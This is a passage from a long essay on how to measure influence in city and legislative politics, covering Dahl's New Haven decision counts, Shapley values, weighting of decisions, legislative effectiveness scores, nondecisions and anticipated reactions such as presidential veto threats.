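Equal shares are a reasonable choice when a researcher knows who contributed but can't tell how much. But the shares depend heavily on who is counted as a separate contributor. In New Haven, the Manufacturers' Association was formally separate from the Chamber of Commerce, but they shared offices and staff, and all the association's members belonged to the Chamber. If both contributed to a success along with the mayor, business gets two-thirds of the credit when the researcher counts them separately and half when the researcher counts them as one.

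Dividing credit equally can give absurd results when many people are involved. If Lee shared credit for a project equally with the more than 400 people on the Citizens Action Commission and its committees, he would get less than a quarter of one percent. Equal shares also reward people who join a project because it is already going to succeed.

### Dividing credit by who was necessary

In *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953), the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a more careful way to divide a joint gain. If the participants joined a project one at a time, the credit would go to whoever turned it from a failure into a success. Each participant's Shapley value is their average credit over every possible order of joining.

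Suppose that a clearance scheme needs a mayor to sponsor it and either a bank or a university to buy the land. Three participants can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Who makes the scheme possible |
|---|---|
| Mayor, bank, university | Bank |
| Mayor, university, bank | University |
| Bank, mayor, university | Mayor |
| Bank, university, mayor | Mayor |
| University, mayor, bank | Mayor |
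| University, bank, mayor | Mayor |

The mayor makes the difference in four of the six orders and gets two-thirds of the credit. The bank and the university make the difference in one order each and get a sixth each. The mayor gets more because the scheme needs the mayor but only one of the two buyers. If it needed both buyers, each of the three would get a third. If the bank had no money, the mayor and the university would get half each and the bank would get nothing.

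The Shapley value divides credit for a success so that the shares add up to the whole, participants who play the same part get the same share, and anyone who never makes a difference gets zero. Shares from separate decisions can also be added together, which is convenient for a count. Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of these properties.

Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik applied the same idea to voting in 1954. Suppose three members of a council have 50 votes, 49 votes and 1 vote, and a proposal needs 51. The largest member needs the support of either of the others, so the calculation is the same as for the clearance scheme. The member with 49 votes has a sixth of the power, the same as the member with 1 vote. In 1965 the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a different index, which ignores the order of joining and counts the winning groups that would lose if a given member left.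 The largest member is essential to all three winning groups and each of the others is essential to one, so their shares are 60%, 20% and 20%.

These indices measure what people could do under a set of rules. The university in the clearance scheme gets a sixth of the credit even if it takes no part in the decision. This makes the indices useful for designing a voting system but less suitable for Dahl's purpose of counting what people had actually done. A researcher can partly avoid this problem by including only people who took part in the decision.

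Finding out what would have happened without each of them is harder. Five participants can form 31 groups, and the Shapley value depends on what each group would have achieved, but we can observe the result for only one. In the Oak Street project, for example, Yale's offer to bid seems to have been essential when the city applied for federal money, but Yale then lost the land for the apartments to another developer at a 1957 auction. Since another buyer existed by then, the project may have depended on Yale less than Yale's president believed.

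The dispute between Dahl and Domhoff depends on what business and Yale could have done with a different mayor, which is one of these missing cases. If we treat business and Yale as a single participant that redevelopment could not do without, and Lee was the only mayor who could have carried out the programme, he gets half the credit. If his Republican predecessor could have done it just as well, and we include the predecessor as a possible replacement, Lee's share falls to a sixth and business and Yale together get two-thirds. This would fit Domhoff's conclusion that the bank and Yale "ruled" while Lee and Logue "governed". The calculation shows how much the credit depends on whether Lee could have been replaced, but a researcher needs other evidence to determine whether he could.

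### When no one was necessary

Suppose a seven-member board needs four votes to adopt a plan and adopts it unanimously. If any one member had voted no, the plan would still have passed six to one. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because there were more than enough causes to produce the result. If people get credit only for decisions that would have failed without them, nobody gets credit for this plan, although everyone supported it.

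Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler addressed this problem in *Distributing Causal Responsibility in Collectivities* (2009) with a test from legal theory. A person passes the test if they were a necessary part of some group that was sufficient for the result. Any board member and three others are enough to adopt the plan, but those three alone are not. All seven members therefore pass and bear some causal responsibility. This seems right, but the test doesn't measure how much responsibility each member has.

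In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed measuring a person's responsibility for an outcome by how many other things would have to change before that person's action became decisive. If the smallest number of changes is *k*, the person's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). In a vote of four to three, each member of the majority is decisive, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. If all seven members vote the same way, three others would have to switch before any one member became decisive, so each member's degree is 1/4.

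The result agrees with the common view that someone who casts a deciding vote is more responsible than someone who joins a landslide. But the degrees of responsibility add up to 4 in the close vote and 1.75 in the unanimous one, so a researcher who put them straight into a count would give the close decision more than twice as many points. To keep one point per decision, the researcher can divide each degree by the total for that vote, which gives each member of the majority a quarter of a success in the close vote and a seventh in the unanimous one.

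The start of New Haven's Redevelopment Agency may have been overdetermined. Domhoff wrote that so many business leaders and planners had been waiting for the federal law that it was futile to trace the initiative to one individual. He is probably right that there was no single initiator, but a researcher could still divide the credit. If either Wells's efforts or the Chamber's letter alone would have been enough to get the aldermen to act, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the letter would not have been enough without Wells, his degree of responsibility is 1.

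We don't know which of these is true. Chockler and Halpern faced a similar problem when they defined blame, which depends on what people believed when they acted. They averaged a person's degree of responsibility over the possible situations, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was. A researcher can do the same when unsure about what happened. If there is an even chance that the letter would have been enough by itself, Wells's expected degree of responsibility is 3/4. The even chance is a guess, but another researcher who finds better evidence about the aldermen can change it and recalculate.

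## Should every decision count the same?

After dividing the credit for a success, a researcher still has to decide how much the success was worth. Dahl gave every decision the same value. According to Domhoff, the eight decisions Dahl counted about New Haven's schools between 1953 and 1959 included eye tests, a programme on juvenile delinquency, new procedures for promoting teachers, and proposals for more library money. In the same years the city was carrying out what *Who Governs?* calls a "gigantic program of urban reconstruction".

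Dahl counted decisions separately in each issue-area, so he didn't add eye tests to clearance projects, but decisions within an area also differ in importance. An eye test takes a few minutes, while a promotion procedure can affect a teacher's whole career. Dahl also gave the schools and redevelopment equal weight as evidence about New Haven when he concluded that different people led in different fields.

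Equal scoring can work even when some decisions matter more than others. Someone who wins a third of the small decisions and a third of the large ones has a third of the successes however the decisions are weighted. The count is misleading when different people win the large and small decisions. That is quite likely, because people with limited time and goodwill tend to save them for what they care about most. A bank that contests only two decisions in ten years probably chooses large ones.

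### The case against the school decisions

Domhoff objects that the school decisions were minor and that there is no evidence they concerned business leaders. Most of the Notables lived in the suburbs, and those in the city often sent their children to private schools. Dahl himself wrote that the Notables' interest in the public schools was "ordinarily rather slight". Both men thought business leaders mainly cared about how much the schools spent. Schools took between a quarter and a third of the city's budget. A Board of Finance, whose members came overwhelmingly from business, prepared the estimates, which the aldermen could cut but not raise.

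A decision about total school spending may well have mattered more than the eye tests, the delinquency programme and the library funds combined, and different people made it. Domhoff's conclusion that business had a "hammerlock" on the schools goes too far, though, because the mayor appointed the board and could have looked for more generous members.

Dahl's defence in *The Concept of Power* was that comparability depends on the research. Researchers studying the Senate may therefore reasonably treat all votes as comparable for one purpose, only votes on foreign policy for another, and only foreign policy votes involving large appropriations for a third. Dahl imagined getting his son to take a bath every evening and brush his teeth, while a neighbour got his own son to serve him breakfast in bed. He thought it fruitless to look for a single scale that would show whether his two responses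 counted for more than the neighbour's one. He also remarked that nobody would regard persuading 49 undergraduates to support federal aid to education as equivalent to persuading 49 senators.

Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 senators by their apparent influence on votes between 1946 and 1954. Senator Millikin came second on tax and economic policy but was in the lowest of three groups on foreign policy. A ranking that treated all the votes as comparable would have hidden this difference.

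I think Dahl's principle is right, but it supports much of Domhoff's objection. The New Haven study was partly meant to test for a ruling elite, and Dahl's test requires decisions on which the supposed elite disagrees with others. If no business leader cared about the eye tests, that decision should count for nothing in the test, and business leaders' absence from school decisions can't show that they would have lost. Business leaders did take part in redevelopment decisions, where Dahl found 27 times as many Notables as chance would predict, though Notables were only a tenth of the participants. A researcher who wants to know how much say teachers have should still give the school decisions full weight.

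Leaving a subject out gives it a weight of zero. Morriss notes in *Power in New Haven* that most of the important issues of the early 1960s concerned the treatment of black residents, including busing and a dispute over integrating housing estates. Dahl could hardly have counted disputes that peaked after his research, but his three fields might have looked less representative if he had started five years later.

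In *Critical Pluralism, Democratic Performance, and Community Power*, Schumaker (1991) tried to avoid this problem in a study of Lawrence, Kansas, by including routine issues as well as controversial ones among his 29 cases. A broad sample is useful for measuring how often different people get their way, but less useful for finding out who wins when a lot is at stake, because most city decisions are routine.

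### How many decisions is one programme?

Researchers who refuse to weight decisions still do so implicitly when they choose what counts as one decision. New Haven's redevelopment could be counted as a single decision to rebuild the city, a handful of projects, or hundreds of votes on land, roads and contracts. Morriss quotes a recollection that the new city centre seemed likely to fail in the mid-1960s until Lee persuaded Macy's to open a department store there. A researcher could count the negotiations with Macy's as part of the project or as a separate success that rescued it.

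In the example ledger, the mayor's clearance scheme passes despite the business association's opposition and counts as one decision. Suppose the researcher divides the scheme into ten parcels of land and counts each parcel as a separate decision. The mayor now has 13 of the 17 successes, so the mayor's success share rises from 50% to 76%, although nothing in the city has changed. The mayor's success ratio rises from 57% to 81%, while the association's falls from 67% to 17% because its one loss is now counted as ten.

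One sensible rule is to count two choices separately only if the people in charge considered them separately and could have adopted one without the other. Ten parcels decided in a single vote would count as one decision, but as ten if each had its own hearing and vote. However, this makes the score depend on local procedure. A school board that votes on every item will be counted as making more decisions than a redevelopment agency that votes on whole plans.

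Another solution is to give the whole scheme a fixed number of points and divide them among its parts, so that each of ten equal parcels gets a tenth of the points. Splitting the scheme then changes the scores only if different people win different parcels, which is when a researcher should want the scores to change. Someone still has to decide how many points the whole scheme deserves.

### Where could the weights come from?

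Money is the easiest weight to find, because budgets record it, and it works fairly well for comparing two building projects. But the total cost of a decision can be much larger than the amount in dispute. If a school board argues over a 2% increase in its budget, the decision is about the 2%, since the rest would have gone to the schools anyway. Some important decisions also cost very little, so weighting by money might count a new city charter or a rule against segregated housing for less than a car park.

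Weighting decisions by the number of people they affect would make broad rules count for more, but it ignores how much each person gains or loses. Eye tests for every schoolchild in a city would count far more than a clearance project that takes the homes of a few hundred families. To correct this, a researcher would have to compare a child's gain from getting glasses with a family's loss from having to move.

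Participants could each divide 100 points among the decisions in the ledger to show how much each decision matters to them. Suppose the business association puts 60 on the tax, 30 on the clearance scheme and 10 on the garage. The teachers' union puts 50 on the pay scale, 40 on the promotion rule and 10 on the charter reform. The association won the tax and the garage, so it got 70 of its 100 points, and the union got 60.

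These weights deal directly with Domhoff's objection, because the association gives the eye tests no weight. But the weighted scores measure how much of what each participant wanted came about, so they don't show that the association has more influence than the union. A group that wants only a new bus shelter, and gets it, scores 100. When a researcher asks people afterwards, they may also play down the importance of what they lost.

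The remaining option is to have a panel of outside experts rate the importance of each decision. Domhoff complains that Dahl picked his issue-areas by their visibility and apparent importance without asking business leaders or knowledgeable observers, whereas Hunter and others had asked such people. A panel would at least spread the judgement among more people. But this partly brings back the reputational method, with decisions rated instead of leaders, so the pluralists' complaint about shared gossip applies again.

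Experts may also have an interest in the result. In the 1980s and 1990s, a newspaper in Norfolk, Virginia, asked state legislators, lobbyists, officials and journalists to rate how effective each legislator was. Cardinal News' *New study ranks Del. Hope as most effective legislator in Richmond* (2026) recounts that some people suspected legislators of deliberately giving low ratings to members of the other party. Republicans, who were in the minority and disliked the rankings, eventually stopped taking part, which ended the project.

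### A weighted count of bills

The political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman have built a much more systematic weighted count. They direct the Center for Effective Lawmaking, a joint project of the University of Virginia and Vanderbilt University, which gives every member of Congress since 1973 a Legislative Effectiveness Score. The score measures how far the bills each member sponsors advance. The Center's *Methodology* describes five stages: a bill is introduced, receives action in committee, receives action beyond committee, passes its chamber, and becomes law.

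The researchers also sort bills into three classes. A commemorative bill, such as one that renames a post office, has a weight of 1. An ordinary substantive bill has a weight of 5, and a "substantive and significant" bill has a weight of 10. The calculation then has three steps:

1. For each stage, add up the weights of a member's bills that reached it.
2. Divide by the total for all members' bills that reached that stage.
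3. Add the five fractions and multiply by *N*/5, where *N* is the number of members, so that the average score is 1.

The stages have no explicit weights, but fewer bills reach the later ones, so each bill that does is a larger fraction of the total. Suppose a chamber has 100 members and they introduce 2,000 bills, all in the ordinary class:

| Stage | Bills that reach it | Points for each |
|---|---|---|
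| Introduced | 2,000 | 0.01 |
| Action in committee | 400 | 0.05 |
| Action beyond committee | 200 | 0.10 |
| Passes the chamber | 100 | 0.20 |
| Becomes law | 50 | 0.40 |

A bill that becomes law earns 0.76 points, 76 times as much as a bill that is introduced but never advances. As a result, members' scores can rise because their colleagues passed fewer bills.

The latest scores for Congress cover 2023 to 2025, because the researchers can't score a Congress until it ends. Volden and Wiseman (2025), in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*, ranked Gary Peters first in the Senate with a score of 10.648, more than ten times the average. Fifteen of his 152 bills became law, and much of the language of another ten was included in laws sponsored by others. Senator John Cornyn was second with 6.562. Sam Graves led the House with 6.793, although he sponsored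 only 17 bills, four of which became law.

The scores also depend on what counts as one bill. On a single day in March 2023, Representative Andy Biggs introduced 521 funding bills, none of which got any further. Volden and Wiseman counted them as one bill. The average House member sponsored nearly 23 bills, so by a rough calculation the 521 would have earned Biggs about 4 points as ordinary substantive bills, enough to place him among the ten highest-scoring House Republicans. Counting them as one was surely right, but Volden and Wiseman made this exception after seeing the data.

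Since the Congress of 2021 to 2023, they have also given sponsors credit when much of the language of their bills ends up in someone else's law. Software finds these cases partly by comparing five-word sequences in the two texts. In the latest House, the new scores have a correlation of 0.90 with scores under the old method, but the change made a large difference for Representative Don Bacon. None of his 59 bills became law on its own, and he still came second among House Republicans with a score of 6.001.

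The weights of 1, 5 and 10 are easy to understand but fairly arbitrary. The most important law of the decade counts as much as two ordinary ones. If we applied the same classes to New Haven, the library funds would probably be substantive and the Church Street project significant, so two increases in library funds would count as much as rebuilding the city centre.

The researchers judge a bill's significance from political journalism. For bills up to 2014, they used the year-end articles in *Congressional Quarterly Almanac*. They now look for at least two mentions in the same publisher's magazine, a listing as a key vote by the organisation Project Vote Smart, or discussion in the publisher's fact sheets. Journalists are a reasonable panel of experts, and they don't write their articles to set these weights. But a bill that is about to pass probably gets more coverage than a similar bill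 that died in committee, so success may raise a bill's weight.

Volden and Wiseman, like Dahl, compare people within separate fields. They reported scores for 21 issue areas in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Interest & Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (2025). Narrow fields can produce extreme scores. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions occasional scores above 100, mostly in areas with very few bills.

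### Is stopping a proposal worth as much as starting one?

The Legislative Effectiveness Score gives no credit for blocking other people's bills. Virginia senator Louise Lucas, who chairs the finance committee, stopped the governor's plan for a sports arena in Alexandria. But Cardinal News reports that when Virginia's legislators received new scores in June 2026, she was the third-lowest-scoring Democrat in the state senate. It suggests this may be because her power has been in stopping bills and influencing debates.

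The speaker of Virginia's lower house scored zero because he introduced no bills. Volden, Wiseman and colleagues (2026), in *Highlights from the 2024-2025 Virginia General Assembly State Legislative Effectiveness Scores*, say he exerted significant influence in other ways that their approach does not measure. Dahl's rules would at least have counted the arena as a success for Lucas.

But Dahl's rules can overstate the influence behind a veto. A proposal has to survive every stage, so its opponents need to stop it only once. If a bill has an 80% chance of getting through each of five stages, its chance of getting through all five is only 33%. Later counts have also found that people who defend the status quo have an advantage. In the latest House, only about one bill in fifty became law on its own, and it would make no sense to credit someone with a veto for each of the others.

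Dahl's definition of power as a difference between two probabilities suggests that a veto should count for more when the proposal would otherwise have been likely to pass. If a bill has a 2% chance of passing when nobody opposes it, its opponents can reduce that chance by at most two percentage points. If an arena proposal with the governor's support has a 70% chance, a senator who blocks it has reduced the chance by 70 points.

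The same reasoning applies to initiations. According to the Virginia Public Access Project's *2025 Legislator Pass Rates* (2025), a little less than half of the bills that survived Virginia's 2024 session passed without a dissenting floor vote. Many of these were probably routine, and sponsoring a routine bill is a smaller achievement than stopping the arena. An AI system's many trivial requests for approval raise the same problem.

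We rarely know these probabilities. A simpler approach is to try several values for a veto and see whether the ranking changes. In the example ledger, the mayor has three initiations and one veto, the association has one of each, and the union has two vetoes. If a veto is worth half an initiation, the mayor has 58% of the points, the association 25% and the union 17%. The association has 25% whatever a veto is worth, because vetoes make up half of its successes and half of all successes. The mayor stays ahead of the union unless a veto is worth at least three initiations, which is hard to believe, so the mayor's lead in this city does not depend much on how we value vetoes.

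### Reporting more than one ranking

Whether every decision should count the same depends on how important the decisions were. Suppose a researcher gives the tax 10 points, the clearance scheme 5, and the pay scale, the garage and the charter reform 3 each. The library budget, the eye tests and the promotion rule get 1 each. The eight decisions total 27 points, of which the mayor wins 8, the association 13 and the union 6.

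| Weighting | Mayor | Business association | Teachers' union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision counts the same | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Vetoes count half | 58% | 25% | 17% |
| The clearance scheme counts as ten decisions | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Weighted by importance | 30% | 48% | 22% |
| Weighted by importance, with vetoes at half | 41% | 43% | 16% |

The association's share almost doubles when the researcher weights decisions by importance, because one of its two successes was the tax. The mayor won more decisions, but they were worth an average of 2 points each, compared with 6.5 for the association's. The union has the highest weighted success ratio, having won 6 of the 7 points it contested (86%), followed by the association with 13 of 18 (72%) and the mayor with 8 of 24 (33%).

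Decisions can differ in importance even within one issue-area. The mayor won three of the four school decisions, which is 75% of the successes if they count equally. But the union won the fourth, on the pay scale, which is as important as the other three combined, so the weighted result is a tie.

As with success share and success ratio, a researcher should choose the main weighting before counting. It also helps to publish each decision's outcome and weight, so that readers who disagree with the weighting can recalculate.

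The report should then say which comparisons hold under every weighting the researcher considers reasonable. In the table, the mayor is ahead of the union in every row, though by only eight percentage points in one of them. The order of the mayor and the association depends on the row. Averaging the five rows and declaring the mayor the winner would be misleading, because the average would depend on which rows the researcher chose to include. A high correlation between two sets of scores doesn't show that every comparison holds, because one person's rank can change a great deal while most people's stay about the same, as Bacon's case shows.

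When the result of a comparison depends on the weights, the most useful thing to report is the weight at which the result changes. If the other seven decisions count 1 point each, the association overtakes the mayor once the tax counts for more than 3. If they keep the weights the researcher gave them, the association overtakes the mayor once the tax counts for more than 5, which was the weight of the clearance scheme. Readers can then ask whether the tax mattered more to the city than the clearance scheme did, which is a much simpler question than who has more influence.

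## What happens to defeats that nobody recorded?

Researchers can only weight the decisions they have found. If the mayor in the example ledger dropped a plan because a banker warned that it would fail, the plan isn't in the ledger, and nobody gets a success or a failure for it. A count can miss four kinds of defeat:

- *Lost attempts*: someone makes a proposal or an objection and fails, but leaves no trace of having tried.
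- *Private warnings*: someone drops a proposal after hearing privately that others will fight it.
- *Foreseen defeats*: someone never makes a proposal because they expect to lose.
- *Silent grievances*: people are unhappy about something but never ask anyone to change it.

### What the missing cases do to the scores

Unrecorded defeats make people look more successful than they were. Suppose the teachers' union phoned the mayor to ask for smaller classes, the mayor refused, and neither of them wrote it down. The ledger has the union succeeding in two of three attempts, but it succeeded in two of four, and the mayor blocked one more proposal than was recorded. If the mayor had forgotten to reply instead of refusing, the union would still have an extra failure, but nobody would have an extra success, so each party's share of the successes would stay the same.

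When a private warning stops a proposal, the record misses both the proposer's failure and the success of whoever gave the warning. Suppose the mayor planned a tourist tax and a ban on delivery vans, and dropped both after the business association warned that it would fight them. Counting these two schemes raises the association's record from two successes in three attempts to four in five, and lowers the mayor's from four in seven to four in nine. On success share, the mayor's lead of 50% to 25% over the association becomes a tie at 40%. The union drops from 25% to 20%, although it had nothing to do with either scheme.

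Foreseen defeats can distort the scores even more. Suppose the mayor had known from the start that the original tax, the pay scale and the charter reform would fail, and so had never proposed them. The city would have the same taxes, pay and charter as before, but the association would have one fewer veto on its record, and the union two fewer.

| Ledger | Mayor | Business association | Teachers' union |
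|---|---|---|---|
| The eight recorded decisions | 4 of 7 (share 50%) | 2 of 3 (25%) | 2 of 3 (25%) |
| With the refused telephone request | 5 of 8 (56%) | 2 of 3 (22%) | 2 of 4 (22%) |
| With the two schemes dropped after warnings | 4 of 9 (40%) | 4 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 3 (20%) |
| If the mayor had foreseen the three defeats | 4 of 4 (80%) | 1 of 2 (20%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |

In the last row, the mayor has a perfect record and the union has no successes. The union can still stop a new pay scale, but it doesn't have to, because the mayor has learned not to propose one.

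People who never voice their grievances make no attempts, so they get the same score as people who are content. If tenants wanted repairs but never asked, a researcher could record a failure for them, giving them a ratio of 0%. Other people's shares would change only if the researcher also credited someone with keeping the tenants quiet.

### The second face of power

An *anticipated reaction* is a change in what someone does because of how they expect another person to respond. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used the idea against Dahl in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). They accepted the pluralists' criticisms of Hunter but thought the pluralists saw only one face of power, the making and blocking of decisions. The other face is keeping a matter from coming up for decision. In a passage that Lukes quotes, they wrote that people have power to the extent that they consciously or unconsciously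 create or reinforce "barriers to the public airing of policy conflicts".

Such barriers include customs and procedures as well as threats. Bachrach and Baratz took the phrase "mobilization of bias" from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out."

The main New Haven example in *Two Faces of Power* was the Citizens Action Commission, which rarely opposed Mayor Lee. Dahl had noticed that Lee was very good at judging what the commission would support. The paper argued that the commission might therefore have been silent because it was so powerful that Lee "ventured nothing it would find worth quarreling with".

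Raymond Wolfinger, a political scientist who had observed Lee and his aides at work, replied that this silence was only one piece of Dahl's evidence. Wolfinger (1971) pointed out in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* that by the early 1960s the commission had a reputation in the city for being under the mayor's control. Relying on a reputation is a little awkward for a pluralist, but a commission that Lee feared would probably not have acquired this one. The reply is weaker for the bankers and executives on the commission, because they had other ways to reach the mayor.

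In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz named the second face "nondecision-making", which means limiting decisions to "safe" issues. In one of their examples, from a study of a small town called Springdale, school administrators had basic grievances but kept them to themselves. They knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that it decided everything by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals. The administrators themselves decided to stay silent because they expected the town's leaders to use their influence against them, so nobody ever turned them down.

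The Springdale case is convincing because the administrators could state what they wanted. Bachrach and Baratz later insisted on this condition, arguing that a researcher who can find no conflict or grievance, even a hidden one, should presume that people agree with how things are. Lukes thought this conceded too much, because the most effective use of power may be to stop people from forming grievances. Dahl had allowed in 1958 that an elite might create a "false consensus" by shaping what people believe, but he still wanted to test the claim on concrete decisions. Counting seems unlikely to settle this disagreement, since a researcher can't record a defeat for people who never wanted anything different.

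### Which non-events should count?

Polsby objected that for every event there is an infinity of things that might have happened instead. A city that builds a garage has not built a swimming pool, a museum or a tram line, but nobody would call each of these a defeat. In a passage that Lukes quotes, Polsby allowed that researchers could reasonably count outcomes that a significant number of people in the community wanted but did not get. He rejected counting non-events that outside observers had chosen without regard to what residents wanted, because researchers could then choose whichever ones supported their conclusions.

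Polsby's rule is good, and broader than it might seem. It covers the Springdale administrators and the two schemes in the example ledger, because in each case someone wanted something. Polsby thought the New Haven method had a reasonable chance of finding such cases if people explicitly pursued their goals, but people who expect to lose often don't.

Wolfinger thought the concept of a "nondecision" had become too broad to use. Bachrach and Baratz's list of nondecisions in Baltimore included conservative appointments to city boards, liberal majorities on city task forces, and even a business association's support for racial integration, which they said divided middle-class black residents from militant ones. If both conservative and liberal appointments suppress a challenge, it is hard to think of an appointment that would not.

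Wolfinger also saw a problem with using a theory of how people would behave if left alone. Suppose the theory predicts that poor tenants will demand repairs, and they don't. Their silence could mean that someone's power stopped them or that the theory is wrong. Wolfinger cited the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that individuals may be rational to stay out of collective action because their own effort makes little difference. The tenants could all want repairs and fear nobody, but still leave the complaining to someone else. People might fail to object to an AI system's proposal for the same reason.

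Richard Merelman called Bachrach and Baratz "neo-elitists" and invoked the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that a theory must be open to refutation. His most useful point, in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* (1968), was that past and present demonstrations of power are the least fallible guide to what people now anticipate. If the mayor fears the business association, the association has probably beaten a mayor before, and a long enough count should include that fight. This is a good reason to look further back, but the argument is weaker for a company that employs half a town, because people can fear that the company will leave even if it has never won a political fight.

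Anticipated reactions can also restrain the people at the top. Wolfinger cites Delbert Miller's study of Seattle, which used Hunter's reputational method and identified a power structure of big businessmen. Most of them favoured a proposed "right-to-work" law, the most important issue during the research, but they were afraid to support it publicly, and it lost. Here the supposed elite suffered the unrecorded defeats, so adding such defeats to a count will not always make business look stronger.

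### Crenson's polluted cities

In 1971, Wolfinger complained that nobody had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. That same year, the political scientist Matthew Crenson published *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution*, in which he asked why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. He dealt with Polsby's objection by choosing one event that had not happened in those cities but had happened in others.

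In Lukes's account of the book, Crenson first showed that neither pollution levels nor the social make-up of the population fully explained which cities took up the issue. He then compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation when it acted. Gary had a strong party organisation and a single company, US Steel, that had built the city and dominated it.

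Crenson argued that US Steel's reputation was enough to keep air pollution from coming up as an issue for a long time. When activists did raise it, the company avoided taking a position. One activist recalled that its executives would agree that air pollution was terrible "and pat you on the head", but never did anything either way. "If only there had been a fight," he said, "then something might have been accomplished!" The threat of state or federal action eventually helped bring about new rules, but Crenson argued that US Steel influenced what they said without taking any action on them.

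Under Dahl's rules, the company would not be credited with a veto for the years of delay, because it blocked nothing. Lukes explains why such cases need more evidence. Any claim that A has power over B includes a counterfactual, a claim about what B would otherwise have done. In an open fight, we can assume that the losers would have done what they were fighting for. Without a fight, a researcher has to justify the counterfactual in some other way and also show how A prevented it. Crenson used East Chicago to support the counterfactual and the fear of US Steel to explain the mechanism.

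The comparison is persuasive, but the two cities differed in their parties as well as their companies, so the party organisation could explain some of the delay. Crenson had reason to expect the party to matter, because clean air benefits everyone a little and gives a party few specific favours to hand out.

Crenson therefore also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended not to become a prominent issue where industry had a reputation for power. A strong party usually reduced the issue's chances, but increased them where industry had this reputation. Crenson explained this exception by the party's wish to gain influence with industry. Cities where business development was a prominent topic also tended to ignore dirty air. This is much better evidence than evidence from two cities, but it depends partly on reputations, and cities that welcome industry may care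 less about smoke for reasons other than fear.

Even if Crenson was right that US Steel had influence that a count would miss, he did not provide a way to add that influence to a count of the company's successes. The thirteen years between the two cities' actions could count as one veto, or as thirteen if activists would have tried every year.

### Why a strong veto may never be used

Vetoes by American presidents are easier to study than silence in Gary, because everyone knows who has the power and what it allows. Between 1945 and 1992, presidents vetoed 434 bills, only about 2% of those Congress passed. Charles Cameron, a political scientist at Princeton, reports in *The Presidential Veto*, a review of research, that the rate was as high as 20% for very important bills when the president's opponents controlled Congress. He distinguishes the veto power from actual vetoes. Congress may change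 a bill to avoid a veto, so the power can affect laws that no president vetoes.

The basic theory treats a bill as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose a programme costs $40 billion a year, Congress wants to spend $100 billion, and the president wants $60 billion. Each prefers whatever amount is closest to their own figure, and Congress lacks the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Current spending is $20 billion away from what the president wants, so the president will sign any increase to less than $80 billion. Congress passes a bill for $79 billion, and the president signs it.

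In general, if current spending is *q* and the president wants a higher amount *p*, the president will accept anything up to 2*p* − *q*. Congress offers the amount it wants, up to that limit.

A researcher would record a success for Congress and nothing for the president. Yet Congress would have spent $100 billion without the veto power, so the veto power reduced spending by $21 billion. A veto happens only if something goes wrong. For example, if Congress mistakenly believes that the president wants $65 billion, it will think that the limit is $90 billion and pass a bill for $89 billion. The president will veto it, and spending will stay at $40 billion.

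| President wants | Congress believes the president wants | Result | What a researcher records |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $60 billion | Congress spends $79 billion | A success for Congress |
| $60 billion | $65 billion | A veto keeps spending at $40 billion | A success for the president |
| $40 billion | $40 billion | No bill, and spending stays at $40 billion | Nothing |

The president gets a recorded success only in the second row, but is slightly better off in the first, where spending ends up $19 billion from the president's preferred amount, compared with $20 billion in the second. In the third row, the president is happy with current spending, and Congress knows that it can't get any increase past the veto. The veto power keeps spending $60 billion below what Congress wants, even though there is no successful proposal or veto to count.

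Real vetoes fit this reasoning fairly well. Cameron, in a book about veto bargaining, attributes them to disagreement combined with incomplete information, usually because Congress is unsure what the president will accept. Presidents threaten vetoes very often when their opponents control Congress, and the threats seem to win concessions. After a veto, Congress can rewrite the bill and try again. It made some concession in 80% of the bills it passed again, according to *Cameron*, adambrown.info's notes on the book.

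The number of vetoes is a poor guide to which presidents were strongest. Gerald Ford relied heavily on the veto because he faced huge opposition majorities after the 1974 election and had few other tools. Congress sometimes wants a veto, to show voters that the president opposes something popular. A low count is not proof of strength either, because a president whose party controls Congress may simply agree with it.

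Cameron admits that nobody has measured the full effect of the veto power on bills that presidents sign. Every president has had the power, so researchers cannot compare presidents who had it with presidents who didn't. They can compare American states with different veto rules, or study how a bill changes after a veto threat. The second approach is more promising for a city, because it needs only two drafts and the date of the threat.

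### Leaders who adjust to each other

Dahl knew that his count of direct influence left out anticipated reactions. In *Who Governs?* he wrote that leaders, like voters, have *indirect* influence, and a great deal of it, because each leader is guided partly by what the others will accept. He sketched a second curve for indirect influence, with most citizens near the middle instead of at the bottom.

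This is a bigger concession than it may appear, because the count understates the influence of anyone whose expected objections led Lee to drop an idea. Those people may have been voters, which would suit Dahl's view of New Haven, or they may have been the banks. As Lukes wrote, indirect influence can serve an elite as well as the electorate. Wolfinger saw for himself that Lee worried constantly about the next election, but Lee could have worried about bankers too.

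Dahl also saw that leaders influence what citizens want. He expected leaders to do this more effectively when they agree with each other, since citizens then hear only one side.

New Haven's Board of Finance is the best case for debating what the count missed. This business-dominated body prepared the city's spending estimates and recommended a tax rate, which the aldermen could raise but not lower. Dahl wrote that the Economic Notables mainly wanted to prevent tax increases, and that the mayor and this board were usually their two most effective weapons. Mayors appointed businessmen to the board to give business confidence in the mayors' financial policies, which is an example of an anticipated reaction.

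*Two Faces of Power* criticized Dahl for discussing tax rates in general terms without examining the board's decisions or their effect on the schools. Domhoff's claim that business had a hammerlock on the schools also depends on those decisions.

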